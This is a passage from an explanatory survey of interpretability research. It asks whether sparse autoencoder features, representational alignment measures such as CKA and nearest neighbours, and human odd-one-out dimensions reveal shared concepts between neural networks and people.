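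Common features were much more stable than rare ones. In the TopK dictionaries, average similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest group of features to 0.96 for the most frequent. A language model that labelled the features also tended to give similar descriptions to highly similar pairs. This suggests that the common features reflect something real in the activations. But anyone looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour has to rely on the least reproducible part of the dictionary. Researchers were still debating the problem in October 2026, when *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argued, in the words of its subtitle, that "functional behavior does not guarantee feature reproducibility".

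### Dictionaries that change with size

Even if every run gave the same dictionary, researchers would still have to choose its size. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a canonical set of features as one that is unique, complete and atomic (its features don't break down into smaller ones). The paper compares eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 features.

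Researchers took features from a larger dictionary and inserted them into a smaller one. A feature that improved the reconstruction of the activations added information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that made it worse mostly duplicated information already there. In the dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 features of the smaller one, including a feature that responded to the phrase "make sure". Smaller dictionaries are therefore incomplete, but this result is compatible with a large enough dictionary containing everything.

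Other features of larger dictionaries were finer versions of those in smaller ones. Leask and colleagues cite an earlier case of this "feature splitting", in which a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three, for letters, digits and encoded text. Features can also combine. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have a feature for each of the nine combinations, so only one is active. The second description is sparser, so it scores better on the training objective, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

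Leask and colleagues tested whether real features were combinations of this kind by training a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. It rebuilt each direction from an average of about four of its own 2,304 elements. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into elements for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given the descriptions of a feature's elements picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

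The elements explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of the Einstein feature may not come from them. A feature with parts can also still work as a unit. People can describe Einstein as a famous German-born scientist, but they also have a concept of Einstein, which they use to remember things that aren't true of other German-born scientists. To find out whether a language model also uses Einstein as a single concept, we would have to test whether its later layers use the Einstein direction as a whole or respond separately to "German" and "scientist". Leask and colleagues didn't test this. They are unsure whether canonical features exist, and recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

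### Neurons or dictionary directions?

The choice of basis can also change what researchers conclude about a whole network. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, ran three online experiments with 481 participants to compare two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or a dictionary direction and nine that did not, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. Someone who can't see what the first nine have in common will be right about half the time.

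For each neuron in the study, Colin and colleagues learned a small dictionary of ten directions from the 300 images that activated the neuron most. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds activations by adding directions together and never subtracts. They then tested the direction that was most often the strongest on those images. In the first experiment, people could sometimes find the right image by its subject, for example because it did not show a monkey. The later experiments used contrasting images with similar subjects where possible, and gave these results:

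| Network | Correct with neurons | Correct with dictionary directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People understood dictionary directions better than neurons in both networks. The two networks' neurons were about equally interpretable, but ResNet50's dictionary directions were clearly more interpretable than the other network's. Colin and colleagues suggest that ResNet50 has more superposition. Its dictionary directions were spread over more neurons, so looking at its neurons one at a time would miss more of its structure.

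These results measure how easily people recognise a pattern, not whether the network uses it. Colin and colleagues did find that the networks' decisions were about as sensitive to the dictionary directions as to the neurons, which leaves little reason to prefer neurons. Since people found the dictionary directions easier to read, this justifies using them in explanations, but it doesn't show that they are the networks' own elements.

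### The same picture from different insides

These studies each describe one network in different ways. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares different networks that produce exactly the same output. Each network draws a single picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and outputting the pixel's colour. Since these are the only inputs, the researchers can draw each neuron's activity over all possible inputs as a picture too.

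On Picbreeder, an online project, people bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked, and one of the resulting networks draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues used conventional gradient descent to train another network to draw the same skull. The outputs match, but pictures of the neurons' activity look very different. The evolved network comes close to what Kumar and colleagues call a unified factored representation, in which each regularity has a single mechanism and independent properties stay separate. The trained network has a fractured entangled representation, in which several mechanisms do the job of one, each in a different context, and changing one property disturbs others.

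Suppose one network draws both eyes of a face using a neuron that depends only on the distance from the vertical midline. Widening one eye then widens the other. Another network might draw each eye with separate neurons that happen to produce matching eyes. Both faces are symmetric, but only the first network has an element that corresponds to our concept of symmetry. Kumar and colleagues looked for such differences by gradually changing weights and watching how the picture changed. The networks with a more unified organisation were much better at varying the underlying concepts. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent on everything we observe and still differ when we intervene.

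So a perfect match between a network's behaviour and ours would not show that the network has our elements. Each of these networks draws only one picture, so they don't show how often large models are fractured. Gradient descent doesn't always produce a fractured network, and Kumar and colleagues don't claim that it does. The addition network was also trained by gradient descent, and each of its frequencies contributes to every sum, whereas fractured mechanisms each handle only some cases.

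### What would settle the question

The arithmetic networks are some evidence that the world fixes the decomposition, since the structure of the task determines the possible elements, though chance affects which of them a network learns. They are also some evidence that machines use different concepts from ours, since few people add numbers by rotating points on a circle. But mathematicians had described these waves long before anyone trained a neural network, so the elements are well within the span of human concepts.

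The view that no single decomposition is right has stronger evidence in large language models, where the features found change with the random seed and the size of the dictionary. It doesn't hold for every network, because ablations on the addition network single out five of 56 frequencies. Even in a language model, unstable dictionaries don't show that the model lacks elements of its own.

A better test would change one proposed element at a time and check whether its effects stay separate from those of the others. If we change the width inside the network that checks a parcel's width and height against a slot's limits, only the width comparison changes, whatever the height. If we change the area and keep the aspect ratio, both comparisons can change. Width and height are therefore the network's own elements. In the addition network, frequencies pass a similar test, but the sine and cosine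 axes within a frequency are no better than other perpendicular pairs in the same plane.

Researchers could run this test on a language model by comparing several dictionaries that reconstruct its activations equally well, on texts and changes that were not used to train them. If the effects separated much more cleanly in one dictionary than in the others, that would be good evidence that the model's computation divides that way. If very different dictionaries did equally well, the choice between them would be up to the researchers. They could also keep training dictionaries with new seeds and count the new features in each. If the model has a fixed stock of features that the method can find, the count should eventually fall towards zero. But it could also fall because a consistent bias in the autoencoder produces the same wrong features every time. Within one model, common features might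 have stable dictionary elements while rare ones have no single best division.

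## Do different machines arrive at the same decomposition?

Small networks trained on the same group of operations learned elements from one family, but different runs learned different members of it. Nobody has listed the possible elements for large vision and language models. For these models, researchers have mostly asked the looser question of whether two networks place the same inputs close together. They use measures of representational alignment, which score how well two sets of activations agree. Most of these measures ignore the choice of axes, so even a perfect score doesn't show that the networks share a basis.

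### What the measures can detect

For every measure, we first run the same inputs through two networks and record the activations, so that each input becomes a point in each network's activation space.

Linear regression predicts a point's coordinates in one network's space from weighted sums of its coordinates in another's. The share of variance explained measures how well the prediction fits. The weights can undo any rotation, stretch or skew, so regression tests whether one network's linear span contains the other's.

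Procrustes distance allows fewer adjustments. We rotate, reflect and usually rescale one cloud of points to fit the other as closely as possible, then measure the remaining mismatch. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) needs no fitting. It subtracts averages, compares the two networks' tables of dot products between activations for pairs of inputs, and gives a score from 0 to 1. Rotating a network's activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, doesn't change the score.

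To compute the mutual nearest neighbours measure, we list the few inputs (usually ten) closest to each input in each space and count how many appear on both lists. The score is the average fraction in common, so it ignores exact distances.

One-to-one matching pairs each axis of one network with a single axis of the other and measures how strongly the paired axes correlate. It is the only one of these measures that depends on which axes the networks use.

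The rectangles show how much that matters. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, write the linear version of CKA as:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Each row of X is one input in the first representation, and the same row of Y is that input in the second. We subtract each column's average from both X and Y, so the three products, divided by the number of inputs, are tables of covariances. ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries.

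Two networks can get the highest possible CKA score, 1, even when their axes differ. Suppose log width and log height vary independently, each with a variance of 1. One network records these two numbers, and another records log area and log aspect ratio. The four covariances between the networks are 1, 1, 1 and −1, and their squares add up to 4. The variances are 1 and 1 in the first network and 2 and 2 in the second, and the square roots of their summed squares are √2 and √8. CKA is therefore 4 / (√2 × √8) = 1. But each axis of one network has a correlation of only 1/√2 or −1/√2, about 0.71 or −0.71, with each axis of the other.

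Conversely, CKA can be below 1 even when two networks' axes match perfectly. Suppose a third network records twice the log width and the same log height as the first. CKA between these two networks is 5 / (√2 × √17), or 0.86.

| Measure | Width and height against area and aspect ratio | Width and height against doubled width and height |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression (variance explained) | 1 | 1 |
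| Procrustes distance | 0 | above 0 |
| CKA | 1 | 0.86 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | 1 | below 1 |
| One-to-one matching (size of correlation) | 0.71 | 1 |

A high CKA therefore doesn't show that two networks share a basis, and a lower one doesn't show that they differ.

### The experiment of 2024

The best-known evidence that networks converge comes from Huh and colleagues, who proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. They compared 78 vision networks on 1,000 photographs of places using mutual nearest neighbours, which measures how much two networks' lists of the ten photographs closest to each one overlap. They also tested each network on 19 classification tasks, counting a task as solved if the network reached at least 80% of the best result. Networks that solved more tasks had neighbour lists that were more similar to each other.

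Huh and colleagues then compared vision networks with language models, giving the vision networks 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. They tested whether pictures that lie near each other in a vision network's space, such as a lighthouse and a harbour, have captions that lie near each other in a language model's space. The language models came from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA), and the vision networks had been trained in five different ways. For each pair of networks, they scored every pairing of layers and kept the highest score.

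Alignment rose roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted text. It was highest for CLIP, a vision network that isn't an independent case because it was trained on pictures together with their captions. The highest scores were only 0.16 out of 1, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real but small. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a major difference between the networks. Some of the gap probably comes from captions that lack detail, since more detailed captions gave higher scores.

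CKA showed only a very weak trend, even among networks of the same type. Huh and colleagues preferred to compare nearest neighbours, partly because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That is reasonable, but it means a large claim about a shared model of reality depends on a measure that uses only each input's closest neighbours.

Size may also matter less than the trend suggests. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) tested a network with 109 million parameters, trained to predict representations instead of the next word. On the same kind of test, it aligned with vision networks more closely than any language model in the comparison did, including one with 72 billion parameters.

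### Correcting for chance

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić identified two ways larger networks can get higher scores by chance. One is width. Even unrelated coordinates have small covariances in a finite sample, and CKA adds up the squares of all of them. Its chance level therefore grows with the ratio of dimensions to inputs, which reached 8 in this experiment. The chance level of mutual nearest neighbours depends only on the length of the neighbour lists and the number of inputs.

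The other is depth. Two ten-layer networks have 100 pairs of layers to compare, and two 40-layer networks have 1,600. If we keep only the highest score, the deeper networks are more likely to get a high one by chance.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by measuring chance directly:

1. Compute the highest score over all pairs of layers, with each picture matched to its own caption.
2. Shuffle the captions, compute the highest score again, and repeat this many times.
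3. Find the threshold that separates the top 5% of these scores from the rest, and treat it as the new zero.
4. Rescale the original score so that perfect agreement is still 1, and set anything below the threshold to 0.

For example, if the score is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.30, the calibrated score is 0.10/0.70, or 0.14.

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 pictures and captions for each pair. It lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the ranking of the language models by performance from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for mutual nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that counts only very close inputs showed no alignment after calibration, so the networks matched in which inputs were neighbours but not in how far apart those inputs were.

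Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They report little evidence of global convergence, which is different from evidence against it, and the correlation of 0.45 is still above zero.

Koepke and colleagues (2026) soon challenged the neighbour result also. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, they objected that 1,024 pictures is a small sample and repeated the comparison with up to a million. With neighbour lists of the same length, the tendency of better language models to align more with vision was much weaker.

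### Structure or distance?

CKA and mutual nearest neighbours differ in two ways. CKA uses all pairs of inputs and depends on distances, while the neighbour measure uses only close pairs and ignores how close they are. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) built a measure that covers all the inputs but ignores distances, to find out which difference matters.

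The comparison uses a minimum spanning tree for each network. We start with the inputs as unconnected points, add the shortest link that joins two separate groups, and repeat until all the points are in a single group. For 1,024 inputs, this takes 1,023 links. The score is the fraction of links that appear in both networks' trees.

On the same 204 pairs of models, after calibration, every pair scored above chance on both neighbours and trees. The two scores rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.968. Then You and colleagues also required the distances to match, by giving each shared neighbour or link a weight:

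weight = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the distances in the two networks, put on a common scale. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. If the distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1, and almost zero at τ = 0.01.

| Strictness | Neighbour score remaining | Tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

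Scores have to fall as the test gets stricter, so we can learn little from the drop alone. The trend with model size also flattened, for both neighbours and trees, which is more useful evidence. You et al. conclude that networks converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

### A reply about methods

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han et al., October 2026) argues that much of the disagreement comes from the details of the tests, and mainly criticizes the calibration. The chance level of CKA is higher in layers whose activations spread over many directions. When we calibrate the highest score over all layers, the threshold tends to follow the pair of layers with the highest chance level, even if the score comes from a different pair.

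In a made-up example, a small language model has a highest score of 0.40 and a highest chance level of 0.20, so its calibrated score is 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. A larger model has a highest score of 0.50 and a highest chance level of 0.40, so its calibrated score is 0.10/0.60, or 0.17. Calibration has reversed the trend, so alignment now falls with size. But this may have happened because the larger model's highest chance level came from a different layer than its highest score.

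Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models and 17 vision networks. They measured the trend as a rank correlation between CKA and model size, where 1 means that every larger model scored higher:

| Family | Parameters | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
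| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the chance level. Shi and colleagues also used a debiased version of CKA, whose expected chance score is zero in every layer. Calibrating this version changed its trend by at most 0.06 in any family. When they calibrated ordinary CKA at a fixed layer, either in the middle or at the end of the network, the direction of the trend stayed the same in all four families.

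This is good evidence that the trend disappeared partly because of how Gröger and colleagues calibrated. However, Shi and colleagues had predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would keep its sign if they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the highest score, and it still reversed, to −0.88. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three model sizes each, too few for a reliable trend.

Huh and colleagues trimmed extreme activations before comparing networks, a step that nobody had treated as important. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the trends for CKA and mutual nearest neighbours were 0.70 and 0.84 with trimming, but −1.00 and −0.92 without it. So even the neighbour trend, which had survived calibration, can reverse when researchers prepare the data differently.

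Shi and colleagues also question the result from larger samples. The ten nearest of 1,024 pictures are the closest 1%, but the ten nearest of a million are the closest 0.001%, so models have to agree on much finer distinctions to overlap in the larger sample. When the researchers increased a set of pictures from 256 to 16,384, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. When they lengthened the lists of nearest pictures in proportion to the sample, the overlap stayed nearly constant. The overlap expected by chance also falls as the sample grows. The measured overlap was about 2.3 times chance with 256 pictures and about 14 times chance with 16,384.

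The drop in overlap also depended on the type of network. Overlap hardly fell between copies of one language model trained from different seeds, fell somewhat between vision networks, and fell most between vision networks and language models. So networks of the same design share fine distinctions that a vision network and a language model don't.

The spanning trees add less evidence than they seem to. Every tree links each point to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links two networks shared. The remaining shared links were more common than expected by chance in nearly all pairs of models, but they showed no established trend with size. The evidence for convergence on a global structure is therefore weak.

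The two networks' distances also differ by more than stretching or compression. Shi and colleagues fitted one network's squared distances to the other's with a straight line, and then with a curve that could take any shape as long as it always rose. The curve typically explained at most about 0.1% more of the disagreement. Most of the remaining disagreement was about which pairs of inputs are further apart.

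### Networks that agree before training

Shuffling captions shows what score two networks would get if their representations were unrelated, but not how much of their similarity was learned. Usama and Chang compared 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions, then repeated the comparison with untrained copies that had random weights. The average CKA was 0.864 between untrained networks and 0.612 between trained ones. Mutual nearest neighbours, counting the five nearest neighbours of each problem, also gave a higher score for untrained networks (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435).

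Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the models' shared design, and that training makes them less similar. The networks have thousands of dimensions and there were only 800 problems, so chance probably inflates the CKA scores. But chance has much less effect on neighbour overlap, which supports the same conclusion.

This result doesn't carry over directly to pictures and captions. Two untrained language models receive the same text and process it in similar ways, so they can agree without having learned anything. A vision network receives images while a language model receives text, and it is hard to see how random weights would give lighthouses and harbours similar representations in both. Although vision and language models agree less closely, their agreement is therefore better evidence of learning.

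Usama and Chang found that trained language models agreed more in their earlier layers than in their later ones. They split each network at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the final answer would be right. Similarity between models, measured by CKA, averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. It was also higher on problems that most models failed (0.897) than on those that most solved (0.830), though mathematics showed the opposite. Similarity between models' representations therefore doesn't guarantee that they reason in similar ways.

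### Features that match and features that don't

None of these scores pairs an element of one network with an element of another. But they show that objects have similar neighbours in different networks while the distances differ, which we might see if the networks shared elements and weighted them differently. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* proposes roughly this. It argues that every object has a small set of attributes, which all good models represent, but each model has its own directions and weights for them. A fire engine and a red sports car share the attributes "red" and "vehicle", so they will be closer together in a model that gives more weight to colour. An object that shares nearly all its attributes with the fire engine will be close to it in any model.

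Sparse autoencoders trained on many different models produced sparse descriptions of the inputs that typically aligned better across models than the original activations did. This supports the idea that sparse attributes carry the shared structure. However, the comparison again uses similarities between inputs, so it doesn't establish that "red" in one model corresponds to a single feature in another. Language models also aligned better on common words than on rare ones, which fits the earlier finding that common dictionary features are more reproducible.

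Matching the features themselves gives more direct evidence. Dravid and colleagues (2023), cited by Huh and colleagues, found "Rosetta Neurons", individual neurons that respond to the same patterns in several vision networks. Because these are single neurons, they are evidence that the networks share axes, at least for some features.

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan et al., 2025) trains one dictionary for several vision networks at once. Each network has its own encoder and decoder, but all share the same list of features, and a description computed from one network has to rebuild the activations of the others. Many of the features make sense to people. But the training requires a common description, so finding one doesn't show that each network would have had those features on its own. For example, a shared dictionary containing "area" could rebuild the activations of a network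 that uses only width and height.

Dictionaries trained separately avoid this problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models* (2024), Lan and colleagues train a dictionary for each language model, pair features that are active on the same words, and check whether the paired features are arranged similarly in both models. They find that these features are arranged more similarly than randomly paired ones. The pairing compares individual features, while the comparison of arrangements allows one model's features to be rotated relative to the other's, so the two steps are evidence for different claims.

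Choosing the best match creates the same problem as choosing the best layer. If we compare one feature with 32,768 unrelated ones on 1,000 words, the best correlation will be about 0.14 by chance, assuming the activations follow a bell curve. The problem is worse for rare features, because two features that are each active on only one of the words will match perfectly if it happens to be the same word. A list of matched features is therefore convincing only if the features also match on new text.

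*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni et al., 2025) looks for concepts that one vision network has and another lacks. It extracts concepts from the first network and uses regression to predict them from the second network's activations. A concept counts as unique to the first network if the regression can't predict it. This is a strict test, because the regression can combine everything in the second network. For example, "area" would not count as unique when compared with a network that records log width and log height, even though no single axis there matches it. So a concept that the regression can't predict is probably missing from the other network's linear span, whereas one that only lacks a one-to-one match may just be missing from its basis.

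### Translating between networks

If two networks represent the same things, we should be able to translate between them. Researchers have tried this with model stitching, which attaches the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) joined a network trained to recognise objects to one trained to recognise places, with a small trained layer in between, and the combined network still worked well. Early layers were easier to exchange than later ones. Like regression, stitching tests for a similar span and provides little evidence about the axes.

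According to Huh and colleagues, Moschella and colleagues (2022) connected an encoder trained on English to a decoder trained on French without training a layer between them. They linked the two using the similarities between inputs, which don't depend on the axes either.

Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, go further by translating text embeddings from one model to another without paired examples. An embedding is the vector that a model produces for a whole text. They start with unrelated collections of vectors from the two models and no record of any text that both have processed. They train a translator so that its output resembles the second model's vectors, translating a vector there and back returns the original, and texts with similar vectors still have similar vectors after translation.

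We can match texts between two models without shared axes by comparing the distances between the texts. Suppose one model places three texts at distances of 3, 4 and 5 from each other, and another model does the same with different coordinates. The texts form a triangle in each space, and we can match the corners by the lengths of the sides. The text where the sides of 3 and 4 meet in one space must be the text where they meet in the other. If all the sides had the same length, we couldn't tell the corners apart. The round cloud of rectangles has the same problem, because it looks the same after any rotation.

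Translation without pairs therefore needs a shared geometry that is irregular enough to rule out wrong matches. The two models don't need to share axes, because the translator can learn the rotation. Their distances don't have to match exactly, because Jha and colleagues' translator is a neural network that can bend the space. But a flexible enough translator could turn one cloud into the other while putting most texts in the wrong places. A translation succeeds only if each vector lands near the one the second model gives to the same text, and Jha and colleagues report that this works for a range of text models. Those models all learned from written language, which makes translating between them easier than translating between pictures and captions.

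Someone who had found a direction for "legal document" in one model could use such a translator to look for the corresponding direction in another. The translation would work equally well whether the second model represented the concept as a single element or as a mixture of "formal", "contract" and "long".

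## Do machine dimensions match human ones?

Researchers can record every activation in a network, but they have to infer the dimensions of human concepts from behaviour, usually from judgements about which things are alike. The assumptions behind their methods partly determine which dimensions they find.

### Finding dimensions in people's choices

Most of the recent comparisons use the odd-one-out task. A person sees pictures of three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The third object affects what counts as similar. A dog and a cat belong together when the third picture shows a hammer, but someone may single out the cat when the third shows a wolf. The pictures come from THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects, which form about 1.06 billion possible triplets. Martin Hebart and colleagues therefore collected 4.7 million judgements on a sample of them.

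The next step is to find a short list of numbers for each object that predicts the choices:

1. Give each object a random list of numbers, one per dimension, none of them negative.
2. Measure the similarity of two objects by the dot product of their lists.
3. For objects i, j and k with lists xᵢ, xⱼ and xₖ, predict how often people will pick k:

   P(k is the odd one out) = exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ · xₖ) + exp(xⱼ · xₖ)]

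4. Adjust the numbers to fit the actual choices, with a penalty that pushes most of them to zero.
5. Drop the dimensions that end up close to zero for nearly every object.

Suppose there are two dimensions, "animal" and "red". A dog is (2, 0), a ladybird is (1, 1) and a fire engine is (0, 2). The dot product of the ladybird with either of the others is 2, and that of the dog with the fire engine is 0. The formula predicts that people will pick the dog as the odd one out 47% of the time, the fire engine 47% and the ladybird 6%.

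Other axes would fit the choices as well as "animal" and "red" do. The formula uses only dot products, so turning both axes by 45 degrees would leave every predicted choice the same. The fitting rules select "animal" and "red" over the turned axes. The turn would put the fire engine at (1.41, −1.41), and the rules forbid negative numbers. It would also raise the penalty, because the sizes of all the coordinates would add up to 7.07 instead of 6. The human dimensions therefore depend on the same assumption as those of a sparse autoencoder, that good descriptions are short.

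This method gives 66 dimensions for the THINGS pictures. People can interpret them, and *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* gives "red", "round" and "animal-related" as examples. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the dimensions predict 64.1% of individual choices. Guessing would predict 33.3%, and people's choices are too inconsistent for any method to predict more than about 67.2%, so the dimensions capture most of what is predictable.

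However, people may not use these dimensions for everything. *Core dimensions of human material perception* used 600 photographs of materials and found 36 dimensions, including "green" and "repetitive". The dimensions can also depend on the instructions, because each instruction gives weight to different properties. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, separate groups therefore judged the same 190 objects by appearance, by function or by where someone would find them.

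### Dimensions without fixed axes

Long before anyone compared people with neural networks, psychologists asked whether people have fixed axes. Wendell Garner and others distinguished separable dimensions from integral ones. Size and shade of grey are separable, since people can sort shapes by size about as fast when the shade varies as when it stays the same. Hue and saturation (how vivid a colour is) are integral. People sorting colour chips by saturation slow down when the hue varies, as if they couldn't attend to one without the other.

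Similarity judgements tend to differ in the same way. People's judgements best fit the sum of the differences on each dimension when the dimensions are separable, and better fit the straight-line distance when they are integral. Suppose two things differ by 3 units on one dimension and 4 on another. The sum is 7 and the straight-line distance is 5. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the differences become 4.95 and 0.71, so the sum falls to 5.66 but the straight-line distance is still 5. We can therefore find people's axes by checking which ones fit best if their judgements follow the sum, but not if they follow the straight-line distance, because then every rotation fits equally well.

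For integral dimensions, similarity judgements therefore give no reason to prefer one pair of axes over another. The odd-one-out method would still return particular axes, because its fitting rules require them. If a network's colour dimensions then failed to match the human ones, the two sets might be different descriptions of the same colours.

### Whose dimensions?

The 66 dimensions also describe a group of people rather than any one person. According to Du and colleagues, 12,340 people made the 4.7 million judgements, or about 380 each. That is far too few to estimate one person's values on the dimensions for 1,854 objects, so the method pools everyone's judgements. If half of the participants group tomatoes with fruit and half with vegetables, the pooled description will make the tomato partly both, even if no participant thinks of it that way.

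The limit is about 67% because people often disagree on this task. Even someone who predicted the most common answer to every triplet would be wrong about a third of the time. Some of this disagreement arises because the same person may answer differently on another day, but some may arise because people have different concepts. Cognitive scientists also measure differences in concepts directly. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) cites a 2023 study by Marti and colleagues that compares what words mean to different people by looking at which words each person considers similar in meaning.

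"The human basis" is therefore an idealisation. To decide whether a machine's concept of a tomato is foreign, we should ask whether it differs from people's concepts more than their concepts differ from each other. We can't learn this by comparing the machine's dimensions with the pooled human ones.

### A vision network takes the same test

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) applied the odd-one-out method to VGG-16, a neural network that classifies images, using 24,102 pictures of the THINGS objects. For each of 20 million triplets, they found the two pictures whose activations in the layer just before the output had the largest dot product, and counted the third picture as the network's choice. They then used a newer version of the method to fit dimensions to the network's choices and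 to the human ones, and got 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

Many of the network's dimensions looked familiar, such as "food-related", "round" and "green". But two raters, who didn't know which dimensions came from people, judged most of the human dimensions to be about meaning and far more of the network's to be about appearance or a mix of the two. Four other networks had the same visual bias, though it was smaller in CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions.

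The similarities between objects in the network correlated at 0.55 with those in people. When Mahner and colleagues paired each human dimension with its closest match in the network, a few pairs correlated at about 0.80, and the correlations for the rest were gradually lower. Even good matches were only approximate. The network's "animal" dimension was very low for some animals and high for cages and mesh. Another dimension that seemed to represent string was also high for other things, perhaps because they were thin and curved.

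The usual interpretability tools had not revealed these differences. Mahner and colleagues had highlighted the parts of pictures that drove each dimension, generated new pictures to maximise it, and edited the colour, shape or background of existing ones. The results largely agreed with the labels, and from them alone one would have concluded that the network had our concept of an animal. The researchers found the differences only when they looked for objects that scored high for people and low for the network, or the reverse.

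People and the network also made the same choice for different reasons in many cases. Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and recorded which removal changed the predicted choice most. For people it was usually a dimension of meaning, while the network depended more on visual or mixed dimensions. Given a lemon, a banana and a hammer, a person might pick the hammer as the odd one out because it isn't food, while a network might pick it because it isn't yellow.

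These dimensions describe similarities between the network's representations, and may not be the elements the network itself uses. The method relies on dot products, which stay the same when the axes are rotated, so it ignores individual neurons even though the layer applies ReLU to each one. A weighted sum of the neurons' activations explains at least 75% of the variance in every dimension, but the experiment doesn't show that the classifier uses these dimensions to recognise objects.

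### Language models and the missing colours

Du and colleagues gave the same task to two commercial models that are now several generations old. GPT-3.5 received a name and description of each object, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the pictures. Each model judged the same 4.7 million triplets as people had. The researchers kept 66 dimensions for each model to match the number used for the human data.

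| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions that correlate above 0.4 with a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | – |
| Objects assigned to the right category | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions needed to explain choices about an object | 3 to 8 | 2 to 10 | 7 to 13 |

Neither model had dimensions for specific colours, such as the "red" and "black" dimensions found in people. The models also divided some things up differently. Gemini had one dimension for fluids and another for containers, while people had a single dimension for fluids. It also had one for insects, where people had separate "animal-related" and "disgusting" dimensions. GPT-3.5 distinguished fruits from vegetables, and wild animals from livestock. Du and colleagues point out that people can perceive these distinctions too, and may group vegetables and nuts under food when they judge similarity.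 So most of the differences seem to be in the basis and not in the span. They resemble the splitting and merging that researchers see when they change the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, so it is hard to tell how many of them reflect different concepts.

Vision networks rely on appearance more than people do, and these language models rely on it less. The difference probably reflects how the models were trained and, for GPT-3.5, the descriptions it was given in the task. The description of an apple didn't include the red colour of the apple in the picture, so GPT-3.5 couldn't have used it. Du and colleagues found that descriptions of the actual pictures brought the model's choices closer to people's.

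A model's answers may also have different dimensions from its activations. Du and colleagues compared the two in open models, using 48 objects. In Qwen2-VL, which takes both pictures and text, similarities based on answers correlated at only 0.38 with those based on activations. The answers also matched human judgements much more closely than the activations did, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.42. Finding human dimensions in a chatbot's answers is therefore weak evidence that there are matching elements inside it.

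In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked directly at the activations of LLaMA3-70B, a language model trained only on text. They gave it a few descriptions, each followed by the word it described, and then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite". They took the activations the model used to predict the missing word as its representation of the concept.

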